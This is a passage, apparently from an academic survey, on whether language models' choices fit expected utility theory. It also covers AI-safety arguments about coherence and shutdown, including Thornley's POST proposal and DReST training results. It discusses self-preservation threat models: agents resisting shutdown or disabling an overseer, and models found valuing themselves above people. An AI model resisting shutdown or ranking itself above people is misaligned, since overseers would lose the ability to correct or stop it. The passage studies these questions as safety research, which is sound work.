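Mikulik and colleagues could calculate the best play in the bandit tasks and compare their networks with it because the tasks' designers had fixed the prior and the reward. Nobody fixes either for a language model that recommends a portfolio or ranks two policies. Its developers train it to predict text and then usually adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. Neither step specifies how much extra return makes up for a given amount of extra risk. An outside researcher can only collect the model's answers and check whether any utility function and set of probabilities would produce them.

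The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and those of Savage, are hard to apply to a language model's choices because they concern preferences over every possible lottery or act, while a researcher has only a finite list of answers. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that no finite list of answers can violate some of the axioms, such as continuity. Statisticians and economists have proved other theorems that specify exactly which finite sets of stated probabilities or purchases a coherent chooser could have produced.

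### Stated probabilities

A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by an agent's stated probabilities but together lose the agent money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. If it bets by these numbers, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents is a fair price for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. A bettor can sell the model both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays, so the model gets a dollar back and loses ten cents. If the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.4 instead, the bettor could buy both tickets from the model for 90 cents and make the same profit.

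Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent's stated probabilities allow a Dutch book if and only if no probability function fits all of them. Suppose the agent assigns $p(E_i)$ to each event $E_i$, and the bettor takes a stake of $b_i$ on it, where a negative stake means selling the ticket. In state $\omega$ the bettor's profit is

$$\Pi(\omega)=\sum_i b_i\big(\mathbf 1_{E_i}(\omega)-p(E_i)\big)$$

where $\mathbf 1_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if the event happens in that state and 0 otherwise. If the stated numbers come from a genuine probability function, the average of $\Pi$ weighted by that function is zero for any stakes, so the bettor can't profit in every state. The harder half of the theorem is the converse: whenever the numbers do not fit together, some set of stakes guarantees a profit.

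The size of the guaranteed profit also measures how incoherent the probabilities are. Andrews limits the bettor's total stakes to one unit and finds the stakes that guarantee the largest profit. In the rain example, the bettor sells half of each ticket and makes 0.05. This figure is useful even though a language model has no money to lose, but it does not measure accuracy. A model that gave rain in a desert a probability of 0.9 every day, and no rain 0.1, would score zero, which is the best possible score.

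Language models often fail this kind of test. Andrews cites Zhu and Griffiths (2024), who found systematic incoherence in several model families. Andrews also cites Paleka and colleagues (2025), who compared models' forecasts of logically related events and found substantial inconsistencies even in models that reason at length before answering. In the same study, more consistent forecasters were more accurate, although consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy.

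### Purchases

A similar theorem covers spending. Suppose a model twice spends its whole income of 10 on rice and beans. When rice costs 2 and beans cost 1, it buys 4 units of rice and 2 of beans. When rice costs 1 and beans cost 2, it buys 2 units of rice and 4 of beans.

At the first prices, the bundle (2, 4) would have cost 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8. The model could afford it with 2 left over but bought (4, 2) instead, which reveals a strict preference for (4, 2). At the second prices, (4, 2) would have cost 1 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 8, but the model bought (2, 4), which reveals the opposite strict preference.

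One bundle is revealed preferred to another if the chooser bought it when she could afford the other, or if a chain of such purchases connects them. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if $x_t$ is revealed preferred to $x_s$, then $x_t$ must have cost at least as much as her income when she bought $x_s$. Otherwise she could have bought $x_t$, which she likes at least as much, and had money left over.

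In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat published the theorem that makes this a complete test. A finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous utility function, increasing in every good and never rising more steeply as quantities grow, would lead a chooser to make exactly those purchases. The theorem reduces the search for a utility function to a search for numbers. For each purchase $t$ there must be a utility level $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$, roughly the value of a little more income, such that for every pair of purchases

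$$u_s-u_t\le\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)$$

Here $p_t\cdot x_s$ is the cost of bundle $s$ at the prices of purchase $t$. In the example, the inequalities are $u_2-u_1\le-2\lambda_1$ and $u_1-u_2\le-2\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0\le-2(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive. So these two purchases rule out every utility function under which more is better, and the researcher need not guess the model's objective.

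A single slip among hundreds of purchases is enough to violate GARP. Afriat's Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) measures how severe the violations are. It counts a rejected bundle as affordable only if the bundle cost no more than a fraction $e$ of income, and the CCEI is the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 8 out of an income of 10, so the two revealed preferences conflict strictly at any $e$ above 0.8, and the CCEI is 0.8. *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2023) explains the index as the fraction of her income that a person spends as if she were maximising, which means this model chose as if it had wasted a fifth of its money.

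The first prominent use of these tools on a language model was *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), in which Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, food, and sharing with others. According to Andrews, the average CCEI exceeded 0.997 in all four, higher than for people in comparable experiments. High scores can be too easy to get, so Chen and colleagues also simulated choosers who picked random points on the same budget lines and checked that these would have scored badly. They also tested whether GPT-3.5 repeated the same split whatever the prices, and found that it responded to price changes more than people did.

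The index depends heavily on which budgets the researcher offers. If the income in the second purchase had been 30 instead of 10, the model could have afforded everything it could afford the first time, with money left over. It could then have spent the 30 in any way without contradicting its first purchase, and a CCEI of 1 would have been certain. More worryingly, Federico Echenique shows in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) that making an agent's preferences less stable doesn't always lower the index. His example is an agent with unstable preferences, like Jekyll and Hyde, whose index doesn't fall for some parameter values. Andrews adds that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and relatively few budgets. That limit is reasonable for human subjects, who get tired, but a researcher can cheaply give a language model thousands of budgets. The result for GPT-3.5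 is still evidence of consistency, but only on a small, simple kind of problem.

### Ranking five hundred outcomes

Most of the questions people put to language models don't involve prices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between descriptions of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Each question offered two of 500 such outcomes as options A and B, and the model had to answer with a single letter. The researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

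They then fitted utilities that vary at random around an average. Each outcome $x$ has a mean utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. The chance that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ depends on $d$, the gap between the two means in standard deviations:

$$d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}},\qquad \text{chance of choosing } x=\Phi(d)$$

The function $\Phi$, taken from the normal curve, converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher mean 84 per cent of the time. A good fit means that a single ranking, with some noise, explains the answers.

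Larger models fit better and had more definite preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly drawn triples formed a cycle in which the model preferred $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. A model that answered by tossing a fair coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models in a meaningful sense.

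A consistent ranking of outcomes needs only completeness and transitivity, but expected utility theory also constrains how a chooser values gambles. Mazeika and colleagues examined this too, and Andrews summarises their result as broad agreement with expected utility in the larger models. He notes that they did not test whether a model's probabilities and utilities work together, which requires a different experiment.

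Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. The researchers took outcomes from the same collection and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Versions of a statement about a polluted river, for instance, might range from slightly cleaner water to water fit to drink. They kept 100 ladders and had models choose between every version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed on a given ladder and statement if it never chose a version less often than the one below it.

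Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3 per cent of cases, its smaller version Mini in 54.1 per cent, and the smallest, Nano, in 25.3 per cent. With reasoning, the figures rose to 58.6, 74.3 and 58.2 per cent. Coherence by this measure did not increase steadily with model size, and adding reasoning to Nano raised the pass rate more than replacing it with either larger model without reasoning.

The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. A curve that climbs from 10 to 90 per cent fails if it dips from 50 to 48 on the way. If the seven rates were all different and in random order, a model would pass only once in 5,040 tries, so even Nano is far from random. But a model also passes if it always or never chooses the ladder's version, and such a pass doesn't show whether it registers the improvements. The standard of improvement came from language models. One wrote the ladders,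 and another checked them after human review.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 are usually far apart in value, so a noisy ranking will seldom produce a cycle among them. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close in value, so noise is more likely to reverse the choice between them. A fitted utility function might therefore predict a model's choice between a parrot and a new property law well, but its choice between two versions of the same policy poorly. Many of the decisions that people might delegate to a model are between similar options like these two versions.

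### Gambles and portfolios

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms separately. To test completeness, they offered a model a choice, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow, and then repeated it with the options reversed. A model failed if it refused to choose or changed its answer. To test transitivity, they asked models to compare every pair in a set of three options. Some sets were moral, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that costs one, and staying silent.

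The continuity test resembles the method for measuring a traveller's utility for Bangkok. The model chose between a certain $20 and a lottery that paid $30 with some probability and $10 otherwise. Tak and colleagues raised that probability from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five and expected the model to switch once, from the certain sum to the lottery. To test independence, they compared a model's preference between two prizes with its preference after they mixed each prize with the same third prize. One question offered a 67 per cent chance of $30 or a 67 per cent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases.

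Models that wrote out their thinking before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered at once. Their choices also depended much more on how a gamble's average value compared with a guaranteed sum. When Tak and colleagues varied that average from 15 per cent below the guaranteed sum to 15 per cent above it, the thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3 switched to the gamble almost exactly where the two were equal. Models that answered at once often gambled at about the same rate whatever the difference.

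In the continuity and independence questions, Tak and colleagues told the model to maximise its monetary gain, because they needed to know which prizes it would rank higher. But a model that follows this instruction will switch at 50 per cent in the continuity test, where the lottery's average is also $20, and will take the chance of $30 in the independence test. The questions therefore measure competence at pursuing a given aim, and success at them is weak evidence that the model has a coherent preference of its own. They are also much easier than Allais's lotteries, which tempt people with a guaranteed prize.

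Most of the models also strongly preferred an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls to one with an unknown mixture when drawing red won the prize. Economists call a preference for known chances ambiguity aversion, and it can conflict with expected utility. This choice alone doesn't show a conflict, because a model that put the chance of red in the unknown urn below one half would also maximize expected utility by choosing the known urn. The choices conflict with expected utility only if the model still prefers the known urn when black wins, since the chances of red and black in the unknown urn can't both be below one half.

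In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster told the model nothing about its aim. They offered twelve models, all answering without prior thinking, pairs of portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a score for every candidate word, and the scores determine the probabilities. With the usual settings, the odds of answering A over B are

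$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=e^{\,u_A-u_B}$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the scores. Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to describe people's choices, with $u$ as an unobserved utility. For seven of the twelve models, Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly. They estimated the probabilities for the other five, mainly by asking each question many times.

| Property | What a full score requires | Lowest model | Highest model |
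|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model always answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two letters for the same portfolio are equally likely | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with more return and less risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Rankings of three portfolios never form a cycle | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | The model reaches indifference somewhere between a worse and a better portfolio | 1.000 | 1.000 |
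| Irrelevant alternatives | Adding a plainly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

The last property concerns the odds of choosing each option as well as the ranking. It is distinct from the independence axiom and more demanding than anything in expected utility theory. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 0.301, which for a single comparison means that adding a third portfolio nobody should want changed the odds between the other two by a factor of more than five. A utility function still describes the ranking if the better portfolio remains the more likely choice, but the model's apparent strength of preference depends on which other options are available.

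Buchanan and Foster then estimated each model's attitude to risk. They assumed a utility of $V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$, where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\beta$ the penalty for risk. All twelve models had a positive $\beta$, so all were risk averse, but the estimates ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. When $\beta$ is about 0.0057, a portfolio with an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 is as good as one with an expected return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30. On these estimates, the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3 should take the riskier portfolio, and Mistral's Ministral 3 should take the safer one.

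Training can change this attitude. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model from Meta on choices consistent with a target $\beta$, and its later choices closely matched that target. The choice of target should depend on whose money is at stake.

### Order, wording and role

Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 for reflexivity, which means that they almost always gave one particular letter. This tendency is the most common objection to all these experiments. Buchanan and Foster observe that it does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but it can decide the answer when they are merely similar.

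Suppose a model's score for the letter A is 2 points higher than for B regardless of content, and its score for portfolio P is 1 point higher than for portfolio Q. If P is option A, A leads by 3 points and the model chooses P about 95 per cent of the time. If Q is option A, A still leads by 1 point and the model chooses Q about 73 per cent of the time. Averaging over both orders removes the bias and recovers the 1-point preference for P. Buchanan and Foster made this correction before calculating most of their scores. Mazeika and colleagues also combined the two orders, so a model that always answered A would appear in their data as indifferent.

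Correcting for order bias is a legitimate way to find out whether a model has an underlying preference, but a client who asks only once gets the uncorrected answer. Tak and colleagues counted the same bias as a violation of completeness. This difference in scoring may partly explain why they considered models that answer without thinking unfit for economic settings, while Buchanan and Foster found such models nearly transitive.

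The wording of a question also affects a model's choices. Tak and colleagues asked a thinking version of Qwen3 to price goods such as a mug and a notebook. On average, it would pay up to $7.89 for an item but accept as little as $5.17 to sell the same item. People usually ask more to sell an item than they would pay to buy it. At the model's prices, a trader could sell it a mug and buy it back for less, which is a small money pump. When the question described the owner as wanting to get rid of the item, the selling price fell to $3.84.

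Assigning a model a role has larger effects. Models that Tak and colleagues told to act afraid almost never gambled, even when the gamble was much better on average. Andrews reports that Wen (2025) found that models complied with GARP substantially less when assigned the role of an economist or a biotechnology expert. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined the related practice of using surveys to find out which culture's values a model shares. They tested whether results stayed stable when the format changed, whether agreement with a culture on some issues predicted agreement on others, and whether prompts could reliably make a model represent a given culture. They concluded that such surveys have significant limitations and need systematic checks before anyone relies on them.

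Defenders of utility functions reply that people's answers also vary with framing, and that economists still fit utility functions to them by allowing for noise. Another reply, from Andrews, is to distinguish changes of role from changes of wording. A model should choose differently when playing a cautious pensioner than when playing a young speculator, so a test should assign one role and check consistency within it. Rewording a problem doesn't change the problem, so a model that answers two descriptions of it inconsistently has violated the axioms.

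His distinction seems right. If preferences are stable only once somebody has assigned a role, the coherent chooser that the utility function describes is the model in that role. Results for one role are then weak evidence about another, and a company that changes its standing instructions to a model may have changed the utility function that describes it. The appeal to human framing effects is less convincing. Noise that averages out over many questions is harmless in a survey, but a consistent preference for the first option would not average out if a bank always listed its own fund first.

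### When a ranking does not motivate

Even a stable ranking might describe only how a model answers questions about preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They studied seven models and four kinds of outcome: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving the lives of people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting different policies. Following the method of *Utility Engineering*, they fitted a utility function to each model's choices within each kind, then used it to predict choices they had left out of the fitting. The predictions were correct 94.4 per cent of the time on average, and at least 88.9 per cent of the time for every model and kind of outcome.

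Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task the model wrote two entries, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promises.

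Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is indistinguishable from chance. The result did not change when the differences in utility were larger or when the models could reason before writing essays.

The models could write better when prompted to, and the judges could detect the difference. A plain instruction to make an effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and entries written with that instruction won 76.8 per cent of the time. Entries from models called "world-class" won 61.2 per cent of the time against entries from models called "skilled". Attaching a harmful cause to success made the work worse than attaching none, with a win rate of 40.5 per cent.

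Zhou and Ackerman found that the models did no better with something valuable at stake than with nothing, even when the prize was a thousand lives. An expected utility maximiser should do better in that case unless it is already doing its best, and the models were not, since a direct instruction improved their work. Indifference to effort might still explain why the two entries were equally good, because a maximiser that was indifferent to effort would do its best for any outcome it preferred to losing, whether that outcome was near the top of its ranking or merely acceptable.

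A model might also treat the sponsor as fictional. An agent that thinks the promised outcome has almost no chance of happening has no reason to work for it, however highly it ranks that outcome. The effect of harmful causes suggests that the promises did influence the models. It doesn't show that the models expected the promises to be kept, because developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, real or invented.

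The study covered only the quality of written work and left out the most advanced models because of cost. Zhou and Ackerman also cite research by Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences did predict their donation advice and their refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advising on where to donate is much like saying which outcome is better. A utility function fitted to one set of choices may therefore also predict similar choices.

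This evidence counts against a strong realist reading, on which the fitted utilities are general desires that drive whatever the model does, but not against the as-if reading. It also affects how worrying the rankings are. Mazeika and colleagues found models that valued themselves above people, which would be more alarming if such preferences led models to act on their own behalf. Zhou and Ackerman found no sign of that in writing tasks, but they warn that it could appear in other settings or in later models.

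### Training for coherence

Andrews proposes using the theorems to evaluate and train models, as well as in research. A program generates choice problems, a model answers them, and another program calculates how far the answers are from coherence. The result can serve as a test score or as a penalty to reduce during training. Nobody has to supply correct answers. Scoring probabilities requires only the logical relations between the events, which are available because the first program constructed the events. For purchases, the scoring program needs only the prices and incomes.

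The theorems make the tests complete, which a list of known biases can't be. If a model's purchases satisfy GARP, some utility function fits them, and no other analysis of the same purchases could show them inconsistent. That guarantee covers only the answers collected, so the next question could still produce a contradiction. Andrews suggests that a second model could search for problems likely to expose one.

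A model might have coherent probabilities and coherent purchases without connecting the two. Andrews therefore includes a third test, based on a 2015 theorem by Echenique and Kota Saito, for whether one probability function and one utility function together explain a series of investments. Suppose a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains costs 2, and one that pays a dollar if it stays dry costs 1. With an income of 11, the model buys 4 rain tickets and 3 dry ones. Later each ticket costs 1, and with an income of 21 the model buys 10 rain tickets and 11 dry ones.

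These purchases satisfy GARP because the second bundle would have cost 31 at the first prices, more than the model could spend. But the theorem assumes a chooser who is not risk-seeking, and such a chooser buys more of the expensive ticket only if it considers rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. The second purchase, at equal prices, requires it to consider dry weather at least as likely as rain, so no single probability of rain fits both purchases. In such cases, Andrews shrinks the larger payoff in each comparison by a common factor until the contradiction disappears. Here a factor of 10/11 is enough, so the penalty is 1/11, or about 0.09. He found no published tests of this kind on language models.

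Some evidence suggests that training can improve coherence. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that its forecasts also became more consistent with one another. It is less clear whether rewarding coherence would improve a model's choices. A model could eliminate the purchase penalty by always spending its whole income on the first good listed, because a utility function that counts only that good would fit its purchases perfectly. Those purchases would be coherent but useless, so the penalty has to be combined with some reward for choosing well.

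Andrews acknowledges that a model that satisfies every axiom of subjective expected utility has a well-defined prior and utility function, but that they "could both be terrible". By design, the penalties don't depend on which values a model has. If a model consistently ranked its own survival above people's lives, the penalties would not correct it. If it did so only under some wordings, training on the penalties could lead it to do so under all of them or none.

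## Whether a capable system must maximise expected utility

Andrews's penalties would make a model coherent only if its developers chose to use them. According to an older argument in AI safety, competent systems will become coherent whether or not anyone aims for it. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro sketched this argument in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, developed a more qualified form. The simple version is that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will accept trades that leave it worse off for certain, and that advanced systems won't make such mistakes, so they will act as expected utility maximisers.

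The philosopher Adam Bales examines this argument closely. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, restates it in three premises:

1. For each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, an agent that violates it will accept some series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain.
2. Advanced AI systems will not accept any such series.
3. Knowing that a system acts as if it maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

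If the first two premises are true, advanced systems satisfy all four axioms and so, by the representation theorem, act as if they maximise expected utility. Bales adds the third premise because the conclusion would otherwise be of little use, but he rejects all three premises.

### Trading with gaps in one's preferences

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent willingly makes but that together leave it worse off. The simplest one works on an agent with cyclic preferences. Suppose the agent would pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. After three trades it has its apple back and is three pence poorer.

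It is harder to build a money pump against someone who violates completeness, because she lacks a preference between some options. Suppose A is a job as a lawyer with a signing bonus of $1,000, A-minus is the same job without the bonus, and B is a job as a musician. She prefers A to A-minus, but she doesn't rank B above, below or equal to either of them. If she were instead indifferent between A and B, she would prefer B to A-minus, because A-minus lacks the bonus. Philosophers call this missing ranking a preferential gap, and they recognise it by the fact that some small improvements or losses don't settle the choice.

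She holds the offer of A. Someone offers to swap it for B, and since she doesn't rank A above B, her preferences allow the trade. The same person then offers to swap B for A-minus, and her preferences allow that too. If she makes both trades, she has given up $1,000 for nothing. Unlike the agent with the fruit, she doesn't prefer to make either trade. If she tossed a coin to decide each one, she would end up with A-minus a quarter of the time.

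She can block the pump by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down, which requires her to remember what she has turned down. She turned down A when she traded it for B, so she refuses to trade B for A-minus, which is worse than A. The rule also works against longer series of trades, because either she still has what she started with, or she has turned it down and can no longer accept anything worse. If her strict preferences are transitive, the rule always leaves her at least one option. She still has no preference between B and A-minus, and could take either job if someone offered her both afresh.

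In his 2023 essay *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, Elliott Thornley, a philosopher now at MIT, argued that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility must be vulnerable to guaranteed losses. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't mention trades or losses. De Finetti's theorem does connect incoherent probabilities with guaranteed loss, but only for an agent that will take either side of a bet at its stated price. An agent with no settled price for a bet on rain can decline both sides and lose nothing. Thornley is also among those who have proposed principles for making a series of choices with incomplete preferences.

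The most thorough defence of money-pump arguments is Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Gustafsson holds that what an agent can rationally choose depends only on the options still available. Suppose two people with the same preferences are choosing between B and A-minus, and one of them used to have A. On this principle, A-minus is permissible for one if it is permissible for the other, because A is no longer available to either. The rule about refused options therefore has no rational basis. If so, preferences that permit each step towards a certain loss are defective, even if the person never takes those steps.

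His principle is attractive as a standard of rationality, and it resembles the advice to ignore sunk costs. It is less useful for predicting how machines will behave, because an agent that remembers what it turned down violates the principle without losing money. Selecting against systems that lose money would therefore not select against that agent. Bales grants that results about rationality may not carry over to predictions, but he suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences does succeed for his purpose of modelling how advanced systems behave. His suspicion has some merit. Once our job-seeker has turned down A, she acts as if she ranked B above A-minus, and over a long history she may come to look like someone with complete preferences. But that apparent ranking would depend on the order of the offers she had received, so an observer couldn't use it to predict what she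 would have done with a different history.

### Where the argument fails

Bales's main objection to the first premise concerns continuity, the axiom that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome is worth accepting. Suppose an agent will always pay a penny to remove a risk of disaster, whether the risk is 10 per cent, 1 per cent or one in a billion. The price stays the same while the benefit shrinks towards nothing. This is odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss, because each penny buys some protection. Bales, following Gustafsson, finds no money-pump argument for continuity.

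Bales doubts that advanced systems will avoid this pattern as well. A system designed to reduce suffering might treat infinite suffering as infinitely bad and accept any finite loss to make it less likely. A swindler who promised it infinite value in return for £100 would still have to convince it that this was the best use of the money, and that he wasn't lying. Bales thinks it more promising to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, or to drop it and use a weaker theory that rules out less behaviour.

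The second premise relies on developers, competition and AI systems themselves to make later systems capable. Bales accepts that these will tend to reduce exploitable behaviour, but not that they will eliminate it. Company boards are under heavy competitive pressure, and many of them vote by majority. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Firms survive with such cyclic preferences, presumably because few people are in a position to exploit them.

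The same may be true of an AI system. To pump it, someone must know about the flaw, want to exploit it and have the right goods to trade. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect a system against fraud, threats or a better-informed trader. Making a system coherent takes effort that developers could spend on making it better at finance, and exact maximisation over a detailed description of the world is computationally intractable. A system with cyclic preferences might even have a reason to keep the cycle when designing its successor. If it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a successor that ranked X above Z would pay to replace Z with X, even though the original system prefers Z.

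Bales concludes that systems do face pressure to maximise expected utility, but more in some situations than in others. They will probably come closer to doing so in situations that arise often, especially where people could exploit them. The small money pump in Qwen3's prices for mugs and notebooks would fit this conclusion, because few people trade such goods with a language model.

Bales's objection to the third premise applies even to a system that satisfies every axiom. An observer can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility by choosing the utilities to fit. The agent that paid three pence to get its apple back might have wanted a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. On that description its preferences are transitive, and it lost nothing, because it got what it wanted each time. A utility function is informative only if we have independent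 grounds for limiting what it can contain, such as evidence about the goals that a training method tends to produce. We may learn more from those grounds than from the formalism. Bales recommends using expected utility theory as one model among several, alongside game theory and less formal ideas about goals.

### Preferences that ignore when the system stops

A system with wide-ranging, long-term goals will usually achieve more of them by continuing to run, so it may resist shutdown. In 2024 Thornley proved a theorem about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent people from pressing it, or press it itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) explains the theorem. Suppose the agent cares about the consequences of how it treats the button but not about the treatment itself, and its preferences meet some further conditions. Then it will reliably prevent people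 from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen once the button is pressed. An agent with complete preferences could avoid doing either only by being exactly indifferent, and a slight improvement to either outcome would end that indifference.

A preferential gap is more robust, and Thornley proposes creating one deliberately. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is a complete course of events up to shutdown. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). "Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

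Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a long run (A), a coin worth 1 in a long run (A-minus), or a coin worth 1 in a short run (B). The agent should always choose A over A-minus, but choose at random between A and B and between A-minus and B. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) points out that no utility function represents such an agent as an expected utility maximiser.

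Thornley and his co-authors address the worry that an agent like this would toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown. They reply that outside a simple test, every action leaves some chance of each run length, so the agent is choosing between lotteries. They expect it to be neutral in these choices, meaning that it never gives anything up to move probability from one length to another, just as someone content to let a coin decide between two options has no reason to give anything up to bias the coin.

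An example from later tests on language models shows what neutrality requires. A system is drafting a speech that people will score from 0 to 10. It can spend some time making a later shutdown more likely, but the speech will then be slightly worse no matter when shutdown comes.

| Choice | Shutdown after 60,000 steps | Shutdown after 110,000 steps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
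| Change the odds | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score changes the odds, but a neutral agent compares the scores within each column and leaves the odds alone because changing them lowers the score in both. The argument that a neutral agent won't resist shutdown therefore depends on resistance always lowering the score within each column. If disabling an overseer also improved the work no matter when shutdown came, neutrality would give the agent no reason to leave the overseer alone.

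### A reward for varying the length

To train such agents, Thornley and his co-authors use a scheme called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays many rounds of the same small game without being able to tell one round from another. Each coin it collects earns

$$r=\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

Here $c$ is the value of the coin and $m$ is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. $N$ is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose that length, $i$ is the number of the current round, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $\lambda$ is a constant such as 0.9. The fraction $(i-1)/k$ is the number of times the agent would have chosen each length so far if it had chosen them all equally often, so the exponent measures how much it has overused the current length.

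With two lengths, the first round has a multiplier of 1. In the second round, the multiplier is about 0.95 if the agent repeats its first choice and 1.05 if it switches. If the agent chose the same length every time, the multiplier would fall to about 0.20 by the thirty-second round. An agent that could count the rounds would earn most by planning when to switch, but this one can't, because every round looks the same to it and it doesn't remember the others. Thornley and his co-authors prove that, for this agent, every policy that maximises the expected total reward chooses each length at random and then collects as much as possible in the time available.

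So training can perfectly maximise an ordinary expected value and still produce a system whose choices between runs don't maximise the expectation of anything. We therefore can't infer from the training method alone that the system must be an expected utility maximiser.

Two measures track success. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, $-\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l)$, where $P(l)$ is the probability that it chooses length $l$. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.47 and a fixed choice scores 0. Usefulness is the fraction of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

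$$\sum_{l}P(l)\,\frac{E(C\mid l)}{\max E(C\mid l)}$$

where $C$ is the value of the coins collected and the maximum is over all policies.

The first experiments used a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. A round ended after four moves unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short round and 3 in a long one. Ten agents trained only to collect coins nearly always pressed the button. Ten agents trained with DReST pressed it about half the time and took the best coin in both short and long rounds. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the others, because they learned about both coins and round length from every round.

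The value of $m$ may be unknown outside a board game, so the researchers left $m$ out in another gridworld and made one coin worth more than the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other.

These agents learned a separate setting for every position on a single board. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) instead trained neural networks on 976 boards, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 boards with new designs. They also trained a small language model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. In June 2026 the same team posted an expanded study online under the same title, in which they trained two larger language models on tasks such as writing a policy memo. The comparison systems in the table received a reward only for coins, except in the last two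 rows, where they are the models before DReST training.

| System | Neutrality, comparison | Neutrality, DReST | Usefulness, comparison | Usefulness, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, one board | 0.199 | 0.995 | 0.936 | 0.900 |
| PPO networks, new boards | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
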